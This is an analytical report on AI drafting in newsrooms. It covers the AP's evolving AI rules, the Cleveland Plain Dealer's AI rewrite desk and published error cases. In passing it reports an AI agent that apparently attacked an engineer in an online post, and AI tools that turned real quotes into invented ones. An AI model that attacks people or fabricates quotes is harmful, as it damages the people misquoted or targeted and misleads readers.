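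The union also has to account for the fact that the AP sells mainly to other businesses. Big newspaper companies now provide 10 percent of its income, while its revenue from technology companies has tripled in four years. Google, for example, pays it for news to deliver through the Gemini chatbot. A company that wants facts for a chatbot has little reason to pay extra for a well-written opening paragraph. It may pay to know that a reporter witnessed the events, which is a reason to keep human reporting but doesn't justify having people write the articles.

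Some customers do care about the text itself, and a guarantee of human authorship could be worth money to the businesses that Rinehart described in 2025 as setting limits on generative AI. The AP also has readers at apnews.com, which earns money from advertising and donations. To offer such a guarantee, the AP would have to decide what "created by human journalists" covers, because it already allows AI to translate and summarise. If a reporter writes a story in English and a model translates it into Spanish, people reading the Spanish version see only the model's wording.

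## The AP's rules, and the view that AI should assist but not write

The News Media Guild wanted the AP to market its stories as the work of human journalists. That claim would need a small exception, because the AP has automated its reports on company earnings since 2014.

The method was much simpler than a language model. Someone writes the sentences in advance, with gaps for the company's name, its profit and so on, and a program fills the gaps from a table of figures. Rules determine which phrases it uses. If a company earned 14 cents a share and analysts had expected 12, for example, the program uses the sentence about beating expectations instead of the one about falling short. The AP said at the outset that it would go from about 300 earnings stories a quarter, which its reporters wrote by hand, to as many as 4,400. By 2023 it was also automating some local sports stories, according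 to Gizmodo.

A template can't make up a quote, because a person wrote every sentence it can produce. Its mistakes come from bad figures or from events that its author didn't foresee. If a company splits each of its shares into seven and nobody adjusts the program, the article may report that the share price has collapsed. If the chief executive resigned that morning, the article will leave this out unless the data includes resignations.

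A language model can handle the resignation, and a reporter's untidy notes, because it composes new sentences. For the same reason, it can make mistakes that nobody anticipated, so an editor has to read every draft instead of testing a template once. The earnings stories are therefore poor evidence that AI drafting is reliable. They do show that the AP was willing to publish articles without a writer when the facts were already in a table and its reporters could never have covered most of the companies.

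### The rule of August 2023

Poynter (2023) reported that the AP released its first guidance on generative AI on 16 August 2023. Amanda Barrett, then its vice president for standards and inclusion, told Fortune (2023) that the aim was to allow "a little experimentation" while staying safe. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett wrote that staff could try ChatGPT cautiously but that they "do not use it to create publishable content". They had to treat any generative AI output as unvetted source material. She also urged them not to put confidential information into such tools.

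In its 2023 guidance, the AP said the central role of its journalists would not change, and described that role as "gathering, evaluating and ordering facts into news stories". Gathering and evaluating facts are reporting, but ordering them into a story is a large part of writing. The AP's description of the job therefore included the part that Rinehart later suggested giving to a model.

The wording left gaps. The ban on creating publishable content named only ChatGPT. The rule about unvetted material covered every generative AI tool, but it addressed only whether information was reliable enough to publish, not who had written the sentences. A reporter who drafted a story with Claude and checked every fact could have claimed to follow the letter of the rules, though hardly their spirit.

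Barrett also asked journalists to take care that material from outside the AP was free of AI-generated content. An AP editor who wanted to use a story from a newspaper like the Plain Dealer would therefore have had to find out how the paper produced it.

In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* mentioned the AP's standards among the models newsrooms had used to write their own, and it still directed readers to the 2023 page.

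### What the AP built next

Troy Thibodeaux, the AP's director of products and services, told News Machines that when the AP started using language models, some members and customers demanded "nothing that AI has touched" in their feeds. Newsroom staff worried about their jobs. In response, Thibodeaux worked with the standards team on guidelines that they would review monthly and update every six months.

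By 2025 the AP had two firm prohibitions, according to the same interview: no generated imagery, and no content delivered to customers unless a journalist had reviewed it. The second is considerably looser than the 2023 ban, under which staff could not publish a model's output. The account is not in the AP's own words, though, and News Machines credits Claude with additional research and the first draft of its article.

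The AP had also built an editorial assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. It translated stories from English into Spanish, suggested headlines, produced bullet-point summaries and created "write-throughs" for developing stories. A write-through is a new version of an article that replaces the one customers already have, so producing one is very close to writing news. The AP kept the assistant outside its publishing system and used it for experiments.

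Local Lede, the AP's most ambitious tool for local newsrooms, sends them tips but does not write articles. The AP developed it with a company called Applied XL. It monitors more than 430 federal agencies for decisions that might make a local story, such as a fine for a polluting factory, and sends newsrooms in the area a tip with phone numbers to call. It grew from five pilot organisations to ten states, but Thibodeaux was disappointed with it. Newsrooms told the AP that the tips looked interesting but that they had no time to follow them up. "What they really want is something they can publish," he said.

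That remark supports Rinehart better than anything in her own published messages. The AP had given local editors a tool that assisted without writing, and many of them were too short-staffed to use it. This doesn't mean they wanted AI to write the article, since a finished story from an AP reporter would have suited them just as well, but the AP could not afford to supply one for every federal fine in ten states.

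### The revision of 2026

The AP published two easily confused sets of guidance on AI in 2026. The first, released in May, was an expanded AI chapter in the AP Stylebook, the reference book that many American newsrooms use. The additions listed in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) concern how to write about AI, not whether to use AI for writing. They include an entry on "AI slop", a term the Stylebook applies to certain kinds of low-quality, mass-produced online content. The AP reporter who used the term on Slack in March was stretching it, since a reviewed draft of one council story is not mass-produced.

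The AP also revised the rules for its own journalists. The revision was public by 26 July, when MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) summarised an account of it from the site Digwatch. Journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription and document summaries, and for help with grammar, spelling, search optimisation, headlines and story summaries. AI must not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review every output. White's newsletter *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) listed an AP announcement of updated standards on 19 October, which may be the same revision or a later one.

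The July coverage does not mention whether AI may draft a whole article. Drafting is not allowed if the list of permitted tasks is complete, but if the tasks are only examples, an AP editor could argue that a draft is acceptable once a journalist has reviewed it. Writing is also not on the list of things that AI cannot replace, so someone who wanted to rule out drafting would have to argue that deciding the order of a story is a form of editorial judgement. That reading is reasonable but not explicitly stated.

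The omission may mean little, because MediaPost's item is a few sentences long and condenses another site's summary. Either one could have left out a ban on drafting. But if the AP did leave the question open four months after its staff had argued about it in public, it probably did so deliberately.

### Rinehart's scenario, task by task

Rinehart was talking about the future when she suggested that a model could write up the quotes reporters collect, and she did not claim that the AP's rules already allowed it. The rules are due to be updated every six months, so the exact text in force in March 2026 is uncertain. But the 2023 guidance, the practices Thibodeaux described and the statement the AP gave Semafor agree on most points.

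| Task | Position in March 2026 | July 2026 coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the event and collecting quotes | A journalist's job | AI cannot replace original reporting |
| Transcribing the recording | Allowed | Allowed |
| Giving the notes to a model | Discouraged if they are confidential | Not mentioned |
| Turning notes and quotes into an article | Against the 2023 rule, and not among the uses the AP named in March | Not mentioned |
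| Adding a headline and a summary | In use, at least experimentally | Allowed |
| Checking the result | A journalist must do it | A journalist must do it |

Her scenario clearly conflicts with the rules only when the model writes the article. An AP reporter who had a model write an article that month and sent it to customers would probably have broken the rules, although a manager could have cited the experimental write-throughs as a precedent.

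The confidentiality advice is a smaller, practical obstacle. A reporter can usually put notes from a public meeting into a model safely, but her notes from a conversation with a police officer may contain a name she has promised to protect. She would have to remove it first, which takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Assisting without writing

Many journalists who use AI every day would still not let it write their articles. Eyes Only Media (2026), a local publisher in Michigan, takes this view in its policy. Its staff may use AI to research, proofread, suggest headlines, summarise interviews and organise notes, but the company says AI will never "even touch" the final text. It compares AI to an intern, as Rinehart did in 2024.

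There are good reasons to let AI assist but not write. If writing is how reporters discover what they failed to ask, as the objectors argue, this policy keeps that benefit while letting AI transcribe interviews. Mistakes in the permitted tasks are also fairly easy to catch, since a reporter can check a doubtful quote against the recording. But the newsroom gives up most of the extra workday a week that Quinn says his reporters gained.

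The line between assisting and writing is also less clear than it sounds. A proofreading tool that moves a comma changes the final text, and an editor who accepts a suggested headline publishes AI-written words in the most-read line of the story. Eyes Only Media presumably means that AI must not write the body of an article, which is a sensible rule but narrower than its slogan.

Max Tani, who published Rinehart's messages, opposes AI writing for a different reason. He argued that newsrooms should want tools that do what journalists cannot do now, and journalists can already write. The AP has several such tools. In March 2025 the Trump administration released some 2,200 files on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, totalling more than 63,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would have needed about 2,100 hours to read them, or roughly a year of full-time work. According to News Machines,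 the AP's data and AI teams built a system that summarised the documents and identified passages that earlier releases had blacked out. The AP's Minutes Project transcribes public meetings and sends reporters the keywords, which helps them cover meetings they cannot attend. One local reporter told the agency that two of the four school districts on their beat met at the same time on the same night.

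Tani's argument is a good guide to where a newsroom should spend its money first. It is a weaker reason for keeping AI from writing, because whether journalists "can" write a story depends on how many journalists there are. The AP's reporters knew how to write an earnings report, but they could not have written 4,400 a quarter, so the automated stories pass his test. Quinn would say the same of the suburban stories his paper used to miss. Headlines and short summaries, which the AP allows, fail the test because any editor can write them in a few minutes.

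### The ethics code

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American membership organisation, rewrote its code of ethics in 2026 for the first time in 12 years, and AI was the first reason it gave. The draft it released on 10 August made journalists "ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools and technology used". It did not ban AI from researching, outlining or writing articles, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). The committee left out the term "AI" because it feared the term would become dated.

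Nicholas Diakopoulos, the Northwestern researcher who advised the committee on AI, told the magazine that some journalists might be comfortable having an article written from material they had gathered, and that "the deeper issue is you have to be responsible for that". Chris Roberts, the committee's vice chairman, explained the new line in an AP article reprinted in The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). "We don't want people using the excuse of a technology," he said.

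So the draft gave the AP's objectors little support, and it would have allowed Rinehart's scenario as long as the reporter stood behind the story. Its drafters avoided a ban because they knew that some employers require journalists to use AI, and a ban would have put those journalists in breach of their own profession's code. But the emphasis on responsibility doesn't answer the complaint about who takes the blame, because the draft's line on technology doesn't cover the manager who chose the tool, unless he also counts as a journalist.

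The society has since adopted a revised code, which its board endorsed on 25 September and 93 percent of voting members approved in early October, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The Colorado chapter says the revisions address "artificial intelligence and machine-generated content", so the final wording may be more specific than the August draft. The code is voluntary, and the society cannot enforce it.

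### Hard cases

Suppose a reporter writes 900 words about a hospital that may close, and a model condenses them into three bullet points at the top of the page. Many readers will read only the bullets, so the version they see is the one the model wrote. Barrett's 2023 rule would have barred the AP from publishing such a summary, but the AP now allows it.

The AP was probably right to change its mind. By the time the model summarizes a story, the reporter has already decided what matters and made the phone calls that the writing prompted. The summary can still be wrong, for instance by turning "may close" into "will close", but an editor can check three bullets against a 900-word story in a minute or two. The same reasoning applies to translation if the person checking reads both languages.

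An update to a developing story is much harder to defend as mere assistance. Suppose the AP has reported a warehouse fire with three people injured and no known cause. An hour later, a reporter sends in two facts: one of the injured has died, and the police have arrested the owner. A model writing the new version has to choose which fact goes in the first sentence, correct the number of injured, remove the line about the unknown cause if the arrest has made it misleading, and avoid implying that the owner is guilty. "Ordering facts" involves all of these decisions, and because customers are waiting, the journalist has more to check and less time to check it. Such a write-through should count as AI drafting, even though a person wrote most of its sentences.

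If a reporter takes the main point and order of a story from a model's outline but writes every word herself, the article is entirely human-written by Eyes Only Media's standard, even though the most important choices came from the model. Hannah Drown in Cleveland, who decides what the news is and has a model write the sentences, arguably does more of a reporter's job than that reporter does.

Connecting AI tools could make the line between assisting and writing even harder to enforce. Kunova (2026) reports in *Can a shared "language" for AI tools fix the newsroom's context problem?* that the AP and Reuters want a shared standard that would let newsroom AI tools pass information to one another from newsgathering to publication. This would save journalists a lot of copying and pasting. But one tool could then transcribe a press conference, another could summarise the transcript and a third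 could add a headline. The AP allows each of these steps, and together they would produce a short news article without a human writer.

A list of permitted tasks will not catch this. A better rule would require a journalist to choose the main point of every story and decide which facts go in, whoever or whatever writes the sentences. This rule would allow summaries of finished articles and forbid the press-conference article. It would also allow Drown's stories, so the AP's objectors probably wouldn't accept it.

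## Can AI write what a reporter has gathered? The Cleveland experiment and the record of errors

The best-documented story from the Plain Dealer's rewrite desk concerns 41 sheriff's cruisers in Lorain County, west of Cleveland. Hannah Drown filed her notes on it in early 2026, and a language model helped turn them into an article that Oremus and Nover describe as 600 words long. Her notes, the prompt and the first draft aren't public, but the desk's editors have explained how they work, and a syndicated version of the article is still online.

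### The cruisers story, step by step

On Wednesday 4 February, the union for the county's sheriff's deputies released a letter to residents accusing the county commissioners of missing more than $57,000 in lease payments on patrol cars. The leasing company, Enterprise, had scheduled 41 cars for repossession the following Monday, according to the union, and deputies were already clearing out their gear. On Thursday, Commissioner David Moore told Cleveland.com, the Plain Dealer's website, that Enterprise had assured the commissioners the cars would stay in service, and that the sheriff was in charge of his own budget.

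Under the desk's procedure, the story would then have gone through these steps:

1. Drown decided what the news was, outlined the story and typed up her notes and quotes.
2. She sent them to Joshua Newman, the desk's editor.
3. Newman put them into a prompt for an in-house version of ChatGPT, which the paper's parent company provides.
4. The model wrote a full draft.
5. Newman checked the draft, including the quotes, and edited it.
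6. Drown checked it again and had the final say.
7. Cleveland.com published it.

Newman and Drown can catch different mistakes. Newman can see whether the draft matches the notes, but he wasn't on the phone with Moore. If Drown had typed $75,000 instead of $57,000, the draft would have agreed with her notes and Newman might well have passed it. Drown can compare the draft with what Moore said, if she checks her recording instead of relying on her memory.

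The two main accounts of the desk differ on how the paper discloses its use of AI to readers. According to Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reporters share the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk" only when they did minimal work on a story. Quinn defended this by comparing AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers have never disclosed using. Oremus and Nover describe the Express Desk byline as the sign that AI drafted an article, and say each such article ends with a note about AI.

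By CJR's account, the cruisers story should have carried only Drown's name. Both accounts could be right if the byline depends on how much the reporter did and the note appears regardless. But then Quinn's comparison with Excel is odd, because his paper would be making the kind of disclosure he called unnecessary.

The note has also become vaguer. An earlier round of AI-drafted articles on the site, apparently in 2024, covered announcements such as a library's flower exhibition and a summer concert series. Those articles carried a note saying generative AI "was used to produce an initial draft", Cleveland Scene reported. The 2026 note refers only to "assistance from AI tools", which could also mean spellchecking.

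The syndicated version, *Could Ohio Sheriff's Office Face Repossession of 41 Cruisers?* (2026), has no note. It appeared on Officer.com, a site for police officers, and is only about 360 words long, so it may be a trimmed or different version of the article and doesn't establish what Cleveland.com's own readers saw. But it shows that a disclosure can easily disappear when a story moves to another site. This matters more to a news agency, because other outlets publish most of its work.

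### What the model cannot know about Lorain County

Diakopoulos, the Northwestern researcher, doubts that models can judge what matters to a community. He told Oremus and Nover he feared that if the paper came to rely on AI for a lot of its writing, its readers would know what had happened but "won't have a good sense of why what happened matters".

The cruisers story is a fair test of this. A Lorain County resident would mainly want to know whether the deputies were about to lose their cars and who was to blame. The syndicated text opens with a "potential crisis" and cars that might be repossessed, and gives Moore's assurance in the second paragraph. The assurance was newer and more important, and it turned out to be right. Jalopnik's *Sheriff Deputies Narrowly Avoid Getting 41 Squad Cars Repo'd By Enterprise* reported that the county kept the cars. An experienced local editor might have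 put the assurance first. But Drown says she decides what the news is, so the choice may have been hers, and many people would also have led with the crisis.

In the text, the union blames the commissioners and Moore blames the sheriff. The sheriff, Jack Hall, said the commissioners had cut the money allotted for cruisers, according to MotorBiscuit's *41 police cars could be repossessed from Ohio sheriff’s office*, which drew on a local television station's reporting. His response isn't in the syndicated text, though it may have been in the longer article. The syndicated text also doesn't give the size of the office's fleet, so a reader can't tell whether 41 cruisers is a third of it or all of it.

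If the full article had the same gaps, the model didn't create them, since nobody can write up an interview that isn't in the notes. But the software "will take whatever you have and just bundle it neatly", as a magazine editor wrote of Cleveland in *The Electronic Rewrite Man*, published in The Lamp. If the notes contain only one accusation and one denial, the model can still produce an article that looks balanced and complete.

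Quinn answers Diakopoulos partly by saying that a human rewrite specialist directs the AI. This answer is weaker than it sounds because Newman had come from Texas and had worked on the desk's stories for only a few weeks, so he can't have known much about Lorain County politics. Drown grew up there, and almost all the local judgment comes from her. Diakopoulos's objection is therefore strongest when she contributes least, as when she forwards a press release for the desk to rewrite.

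Editors can put some local judgment into the prompt. Local News Matters, a local news site, tested this for its news roundup. It compared the instructions it gives human editors for choosing the top stories with those it wrote for an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. An editor in Cleveland could tell a model that readers in Lorain County care about farmland and the sheriff's budget. That would help with familiar subjects, but not much with a story whose importance nobody had foreseen.

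Quinn used to agree with Diakopoulos. According to Cleveland Scene, he had an AI write about the highs and lows of the Cleveland mayor's performance in February 2023, and found that it did poorly when it had to draw on many sources and make editorial judgments. He wrote then that AI tools were "not close to being ready". Models have improved enormously since, so his old result is weak evidence of what they can do now. He now leaves complex stories mostly to humans, which is better evidence that he still sees a limit.

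### What a freed day amounts to

A reporter who works 40 hours a week and files four stories a day has two hours for each story, including the reporting. Freeing one workday a week, as Quinn describes, cuts that by 24 minutes.

The time saved has to be net of the time the reporter spends preparing her notes and checking the draft. Suppose she used to spend 45 minutes writing a story like the one about the cruisers. To save 24 minutes, she has to type up usable notes, outline the story and check the draft in 21 minutes, which is feasible. If she used to write a short item in half an hour, she has only six minutes for all of that, hardly enough to find one quote in a recording. Forwarded press releases take her almost no time, so a reporter who handles many of them could easily save a day.

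The desk also takes up Newman's time. If it uses 40 hours of his week and frees eight hours for each reporter, it has to serve five reporters to break even. At four stories a day each, those five would send him 100 stories a week, leaving him 24 minutes to prompt the model, read the draft, check the quotes and send each one back. With three reporters he would have 40 minutes a story, but the newsroom would be spending 16 more hours a week than it freed. This calculation somewhat understates the desk's benefit, because an editor would have had to read the stories anyway. The number of reporters he serves isn't public.

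Quinn published his figure on 14 February, about a month after Newman started working on stories. Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs* dates the paper's use of the model for its outlying counties to 2025, so Quinn may have had longer to judge. The figure looks like an editor's estimate, and he gave no record of hours worked.

CJR and the Post also differ on output. Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters were producing the same number of stories a week as before. The Post wrote that reporters in the outlying counties "are now expected" to file four a day, which suggests that the target was new. Both could be right if reporters who already had a beat were filing as many stories as before, while others, newly assigned to the counties, were adding to the total.

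But if the four-a-day target came in with the desk, part of the freed day is not a real saving. The reporters would be saving time compared with writing twenty stories by hand, which nobody had asked them to do before. *The Electronic Rewrite Man* is also skeptical of the extra workday, and quotes a J. G. Ballard story set in a world where clocks are illegal, because once you can time a man's work you can make him do it faster.

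Atassi cites Drown's visits to farming families as an example of what reporters do with the time AI drafting saves. The Post also describes a good example of Drown's reporting that did not depend on AI drafting. A tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings alerted her to overcrowding at a high school. She broke the story and wrote it herself, and it led to a longer feature on how growth was straining a small farming community.

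### What the staff say

CJR's account relies on Quinn, Atassi and Drown, who all support the desk. Oremus and Nover also spoke to other current and former staff, most of them anonymously because they feared retribution. Four journalists told them the growing reliance on AI had hurt the paper's quality and morale. One said the push accelerated sharply in 2025, when the newsroom got a paid version of ChatGPT and Quinn encouraged "unfettered use" of it. This person said the paper's AI-generated stories had minimal safeguards, despite its editors' claims of thorough checking.

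Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story drafted by AI. He and the staffer may partly be describing different articles. The complaint goes back to 2025, before the rewrite desk had an editor, and the paper also uses AI to turn its podcasts and readers' letters into stories. Newman could be checking his drafts carefully while other AI copy gets only a quick look. But Quinn's claim covered every AI-drafted story, so it is wrong if the staffer is right about any of them.

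Both groups have reasons to slant their accounts. An employee risks nothing by praising her editor's favourite project under her own name, and a former employee may have a grudge. The critics quoted in the Post didn't identify a particular error that the paper had published, which would have been the most damaging evidence they could offer. But one of them said they were marked down in an annual performance review for using AI too little, even though they had tried to use it. If that is accurate, staff have an incentive to use the tools and to praise them, whether or not the tools help.

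The staff have little protection if they complain. CJR reported in 2020 that Advance was laying off the last four reporters in the Plain Dealer's unionised newsroom and offering them jobs at Cleveland.com. The union unit dissolved that May, after more than 80 years. Quinn puts the number of journalists at about 400 in the late 1990s and 71 now. AI didn't cause most of that drop, because it includes the closure of an entire newsroom years before ChatGPT existed.

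In April the paper began posting AI-generated videos on social media. In one, a talking cartoon of a Cleveland skyscraper discusses a baseball player's marriage proposal. In another, animated versions of Quinn and a colleague chat about marriage-age laws. Neither video disclosed the use of AI, according to Mahadevan and Holan of the journalism institute Poynter. Lindsey Wasson, a staff photographer at the AP, asked on X what the paper gained from "AI slop cartoon reporters". Quinn told a reporter at Axios that he ignored trolls and that "the measure of success here is whether people watch them".

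Viewers could tell that the talking skyscraper was artificial, but they might mistake Quinn's avatar for footage of him speaking. In February, Quinn had told CJR that readers appreciated the newsroom's transparency about AI. The videos make it harder to accept his assurances about disclosure without evidence, though they don't show whether the desk's articles are accurate.

### Which errors could happen to a reporter's notes

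Atassi acknowledged to CJR that the model sometimes makes things up. She said it gets quotes wrong more often than anything else, but that no such error had been published. Quinn told the Post that the desk had not yet had an embarrassing mishap.

It makes sense that quotes are the weak point. A model can reword most of a reporter's notes without harm, but it has to copy quotes exactly, and it uses the same process for both. If Drown's notes had contained only "Moore: phone call would have fixed it, not FB war", a model asked for an article with quotes could easily have expanded this into a full sentence in quotation marks. The sentence would have sounded like Moore and meant roughly what he said, so Newman would have seen nothing wrong with it.

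A newsroom can catch many of these mistakes with a simple program that searches the notes for every quoted phrase in the draft and flags any it can't find. The program would miss a real quote attributed to the wrong speaker, or a paraphrase that was already in quotation marks in the notes.

According to Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the technology site Ars Technica published a story in February 2026 with fabricated quotes from Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in an online post. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words attributed to him. Benj Edwards, one of the story's two reporters, explained that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotes from the source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him work out why,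 and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original. The site retracted the story, its editor apologised, and Edwards lost his job.

Ars Technica already banned AI-generated articles, but Edwards said that he and his colleague had written the text themselves, so the ban didn't prevent the error. He was using AI to organise source material, which many newsrooms with strict rules would allow. A rewrite desk could make the same mistake. The model had turned a person's actual words into similar ones, and nobody compared them with the source, including Edwards, who covered AI for a living.

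The other well-known cases are less relevant to the Cleveland experiment. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a syndicated summer reading list that recommended nonexistent books and quoted nonexistent experts. That September, Business Insider retracted dozens of stories by a freelancer whom it suspected of pitching AI-generated articles under a fake name. *Wired* had retracted one article on similar suspicions in May. As Oremus and Nover describe them, these cases involved invented material or suspected impostors, not a model that turned a reporter's honest notes into fiction. They are evidence that editors will publish false material if it looks professional, which is a reason to doubt human review in general.

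The reading list is a more direct warning to a news agency, because the two newspapers bought it from a supplier and presumably trusted the supplier to have checked it. Newspapers treat the AP's copy the same way, since they pay for it so that they don't have to report the story again. A made-up quote in a Cleveland.com story would embarrass one newspaper, but if the AP sent one out, hundreds of outlets could publish it before the AP corrected it.

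A smaller failure at *The Baltimore Sun* falls between these cases and Cleveland's. The paper published two news analyses that it labelled as generated by AI and, here too, reviewed by staff. One of them twice called Donald Trump the "former president" while he was in office, as Kennedy recounts from the *Baltimore Brew*'s reporting. This probably happened because much of the model's training text about Trump was written between his two terms. The same thing can happen with a reporter's notes. If Drown's notes mention the mayor of a suburb by surname only, a model may add the previous mayor's first name.

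### How faithfully models write from supplied material

The closest published test of this kind of work is *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting-style task based on 300 documents about U.S. lawsuits and policy concerning TikTok. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers questions from documents the user uploads. The researchers varied how specific the prompt was and how many documents the tool had, then checked the answers sentence by sentence and marked each hallucination by type and severity.

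Thirty percent of the answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was about 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. In most of the errors, the model overstated an interpretation or dropped an attribution and presented somebody's opinion as fact.

Dropping an attribution is a serious mistake in news, but it can look minor, as the cruisers story shows. The syndicated text opens by stating as fact that the county fell behind on its payments. News 5 Cleveland attributed the same claim to the deputies' union, whose allegations the commissioners called false. The Cleveland.com wording is defensible, since Moore doesn't seem to have denied that someone had missed payments, and people often drop attributions.

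A summary box above the article on Officer.com contains a clearer mistake. It says the sheriff's office fell behind, "according to the deputies union", but the union had blamed the commissioners. It isn't clear whether a person or a model wrote the box. Nearly every word of the false sentence also appears in the article, so an editor skimming it would probably miss the error.

Hagar and colleagues' figures don't apply directly to the rewrite desk. A page of notes about one dispute is much easier to handle than 300 legal and political documents, which should make errors rarer. But notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences that the model has to complete, whereas the TikTok documents were finished texts. The study also tested tools from 2025, and today's are considerably better. A rate of 30 percent is probably too high for a good model writing a short local story in late 2026, though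 by how much is a guess.

*On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested smaller models that a newsroom can run on its own computers. With such a model, a reporter could use AI to draft from confidential notes without sending them to an outside company. The models searched collections of documents and wrote reports with citations. On average, the documents supported between 92 and 100 percent of the models' claims. At 92 percent, a story with 25 factual claims would have two that the documents didn't support.

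The results also varied widely with the material. On a separate index of hallucinations, where lower is better, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 1.5 on one collection and 22.5 on another. Google's Gemma scored 8.57 on the collection where the documents supported all of its measured claims, so a perfect score for supported claims doesn't mean that a model invented nothing. Good results on many council meetings don't guarantee that a model will do as well with a court filing.

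Models can also be too cautious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a document they are supposed to follow, which the paper traces to alignment training, in which developers teach a model to behave as they want. These departures include replacing "confirmed" or "proved" with "claims" or "alleges", and adding judgmental words that the source doesn't contain. If a coroner confirms a cause of death and the draft says she "claims" it, every fact is still there, but readers will wonder why the newspaper doubts her. Journalists are especially likely to miss this, because "according to" and "alleged" look like good practice.

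Researchers define faithfulness somewhat differently from newspapers. Under the instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports every factual claim in it, but rewording is allowed, as it reasonably would be in most such tests. A reworded quote in quotation marks could therefore pass the test and still get a reporter fired. The paper's subtitle also describes people's ratings of faithfulness as "not locally faithful", meaning that they are unreliable for individual sentences, and editors probably have the same difficulty with a draft that is mostly right.

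### How many errors would survive

Atassi's claim that no errors had reached publication covered about six weeks. Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much such a claim can prove. Suppose the desk serves three reporters who each file twenty stories a week, or 3,000 drafts in a 50-week working year. If Newman catches 80 percent of the errors in these drafts, and Drown or another reporter then catches 80 percent of those he missed, 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, of the errors get into print.

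| Errors per 100 drafts | Errors drafted in a year | Published if each check catches 80% | Published if the second catches only 50% | Published if each catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | about 1 | 3 | about 8 |
| 10 | 300 | 12 | 30 | 75 |
| 30 | 900 | 36 | 90 | 225 |

The bottom row uses roughly the error rate that Hagar and colleagues found, counting one error for each faulty answer. The other rates are guesses. The column in which the second check catches only half may be the most realistic, because the errors that get past Newman will tend to be subtle, and a reporter who knows that Newman has already read the draft may read it less carefully. On the other hand, her knowledge of the interview should help her catch errors.

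On these assumptions, the desk would have produced about 360 articles by the time Atassi spoke to CJR. A desk that publishes 12 errors a year would go six weeks without one about a quarter of the time. A clean record over 360 articles is statistically compatible with up to about 25 published errors a year. That makes the worst cases in the table unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the desk is excellent or fairly careless.

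It also assumes that the editors would have heard about every mistake. People usually complain when they find invented quotes attributed to them, as Shambaugh did, but hardly anyone writes in because an opening sentence lacked "according to the union". The clean record is therefore decent evidence about fabricated quotes but weak evidence about lost attributions, the kind of error that Hagar and colleagues found most often.

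Reporters who write their own stories also make mistakes, and the desk only has to be as accurate as they would be. But neither CJR nor the Post gives an error rate for the paper's human-written articles. Quinn joked in his 2023 column that AI would please the readers who often wrote to him about typos. Lost attributions would be worse than typos, though, because readers can spot typos themselves.

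Better models will reduce errors in the drafts, but they may also make the checks worse, because an editor who finds a mistake in one draft in a hundred, rather than one in ten, will be tempted to skim. In the table, if drafting errors fall from 10 per 100 to 1 while both catch rates slip from 80 to 50 percent, published errors fall only from 12 a year to about 8. If both catch rates stayed at 80 percent, published errors would fall to about one a year.

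## Do editors and readers prefer articles written by AI?

Rinehart's claim about preferences concerned editors only. Her published messages don't mention readers, who might dislike articles that editors are glad to have.

### What editors told her

Rinehart's only known evidence that many editors prefer AI-written articles is what editors told her. Such conversations are good evidence that these editors exist but poor evidence of how common they are. If, hypothetically, she spoke to 200 editors and 50 said they would rather have AI copy, she could fairly call that "many", though it would be only a quarter of them. Editors who talk to the AP's manager of AI products are also probably keener on AI than those who don't.

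The alternative to AI copy also matters. Without it, an editor might have to leave a space blank because nobody is free to write up a council meeting, or spend an hour editing a beginner's messy first draft. Rinehart's sentence describes a harder test, in which the editor could have a good article by a person and still chooses the AI's. Most of the local editors Rinehart met were probably not choosing between two finished articles.

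No published survey of editors from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether they prefer articles written by AI to those written by people. The AP's 2024 survey measured how many newsrooms used AI, but editors may use it out of necessity rather than preference.

Tani gives her some support, writing that she had made a case "many managers believe but are reluctant to make". If he is right about the reluctance, editors might tell an AP product manager privately what they wouldn't say publicly, so she could know more than the published record shows. But he gave no number either.

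Some newsroom leaders have publicly said the opposite. Rubina Fillion, who works on AI projects at the *New York Times*, said at South by Southwest in March 2025 that "we do not use AI to write our articles", according to PR Daily's *PR takeaways from SXSW 2025* (2025). But the *Times* can afford plenty of writers, so its policy is weak evidence of what the editor of a struggling local paper would choose.

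### The customers who said no

Rinehart spoke at the same festival, probably in the SXSW session *Byte by Byte*. Its programme listed short talks by her, Fillion and Elin Wieslander of the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. News Machines quotes Rinehart as saying that many of the businesses the AP serves tell it "we don't want generative AI in our news feeds from you". She added that the AP has to listen to them.

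The newsletter News Machines is the only published source for the remark, and no transcript of the talk seems to be available. PR Daily's account of the festival omits the remark but includes her story about searching Kash Patel's podcast appearances. News Machines also quotes that story from the festival, so its record of what she said there is probably reliable.

The words "from you" make this easy to reconcile with what she wrote a year later, because the same editor could have told Rinehart both things and meant them. The editor of a small daily with two reporters, for example, may be happy for a model to draft the school board story from a reporter's notes, because she can ask the reporter about any figure that looks odd. She can't do that with an AP story about a Senate vote. She pays the AP so that she doesn't have to check its stories, and if a model had written one, she would be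 relying on a review she had never seen. She might also wonder why she was paying for prose she could generate herself.

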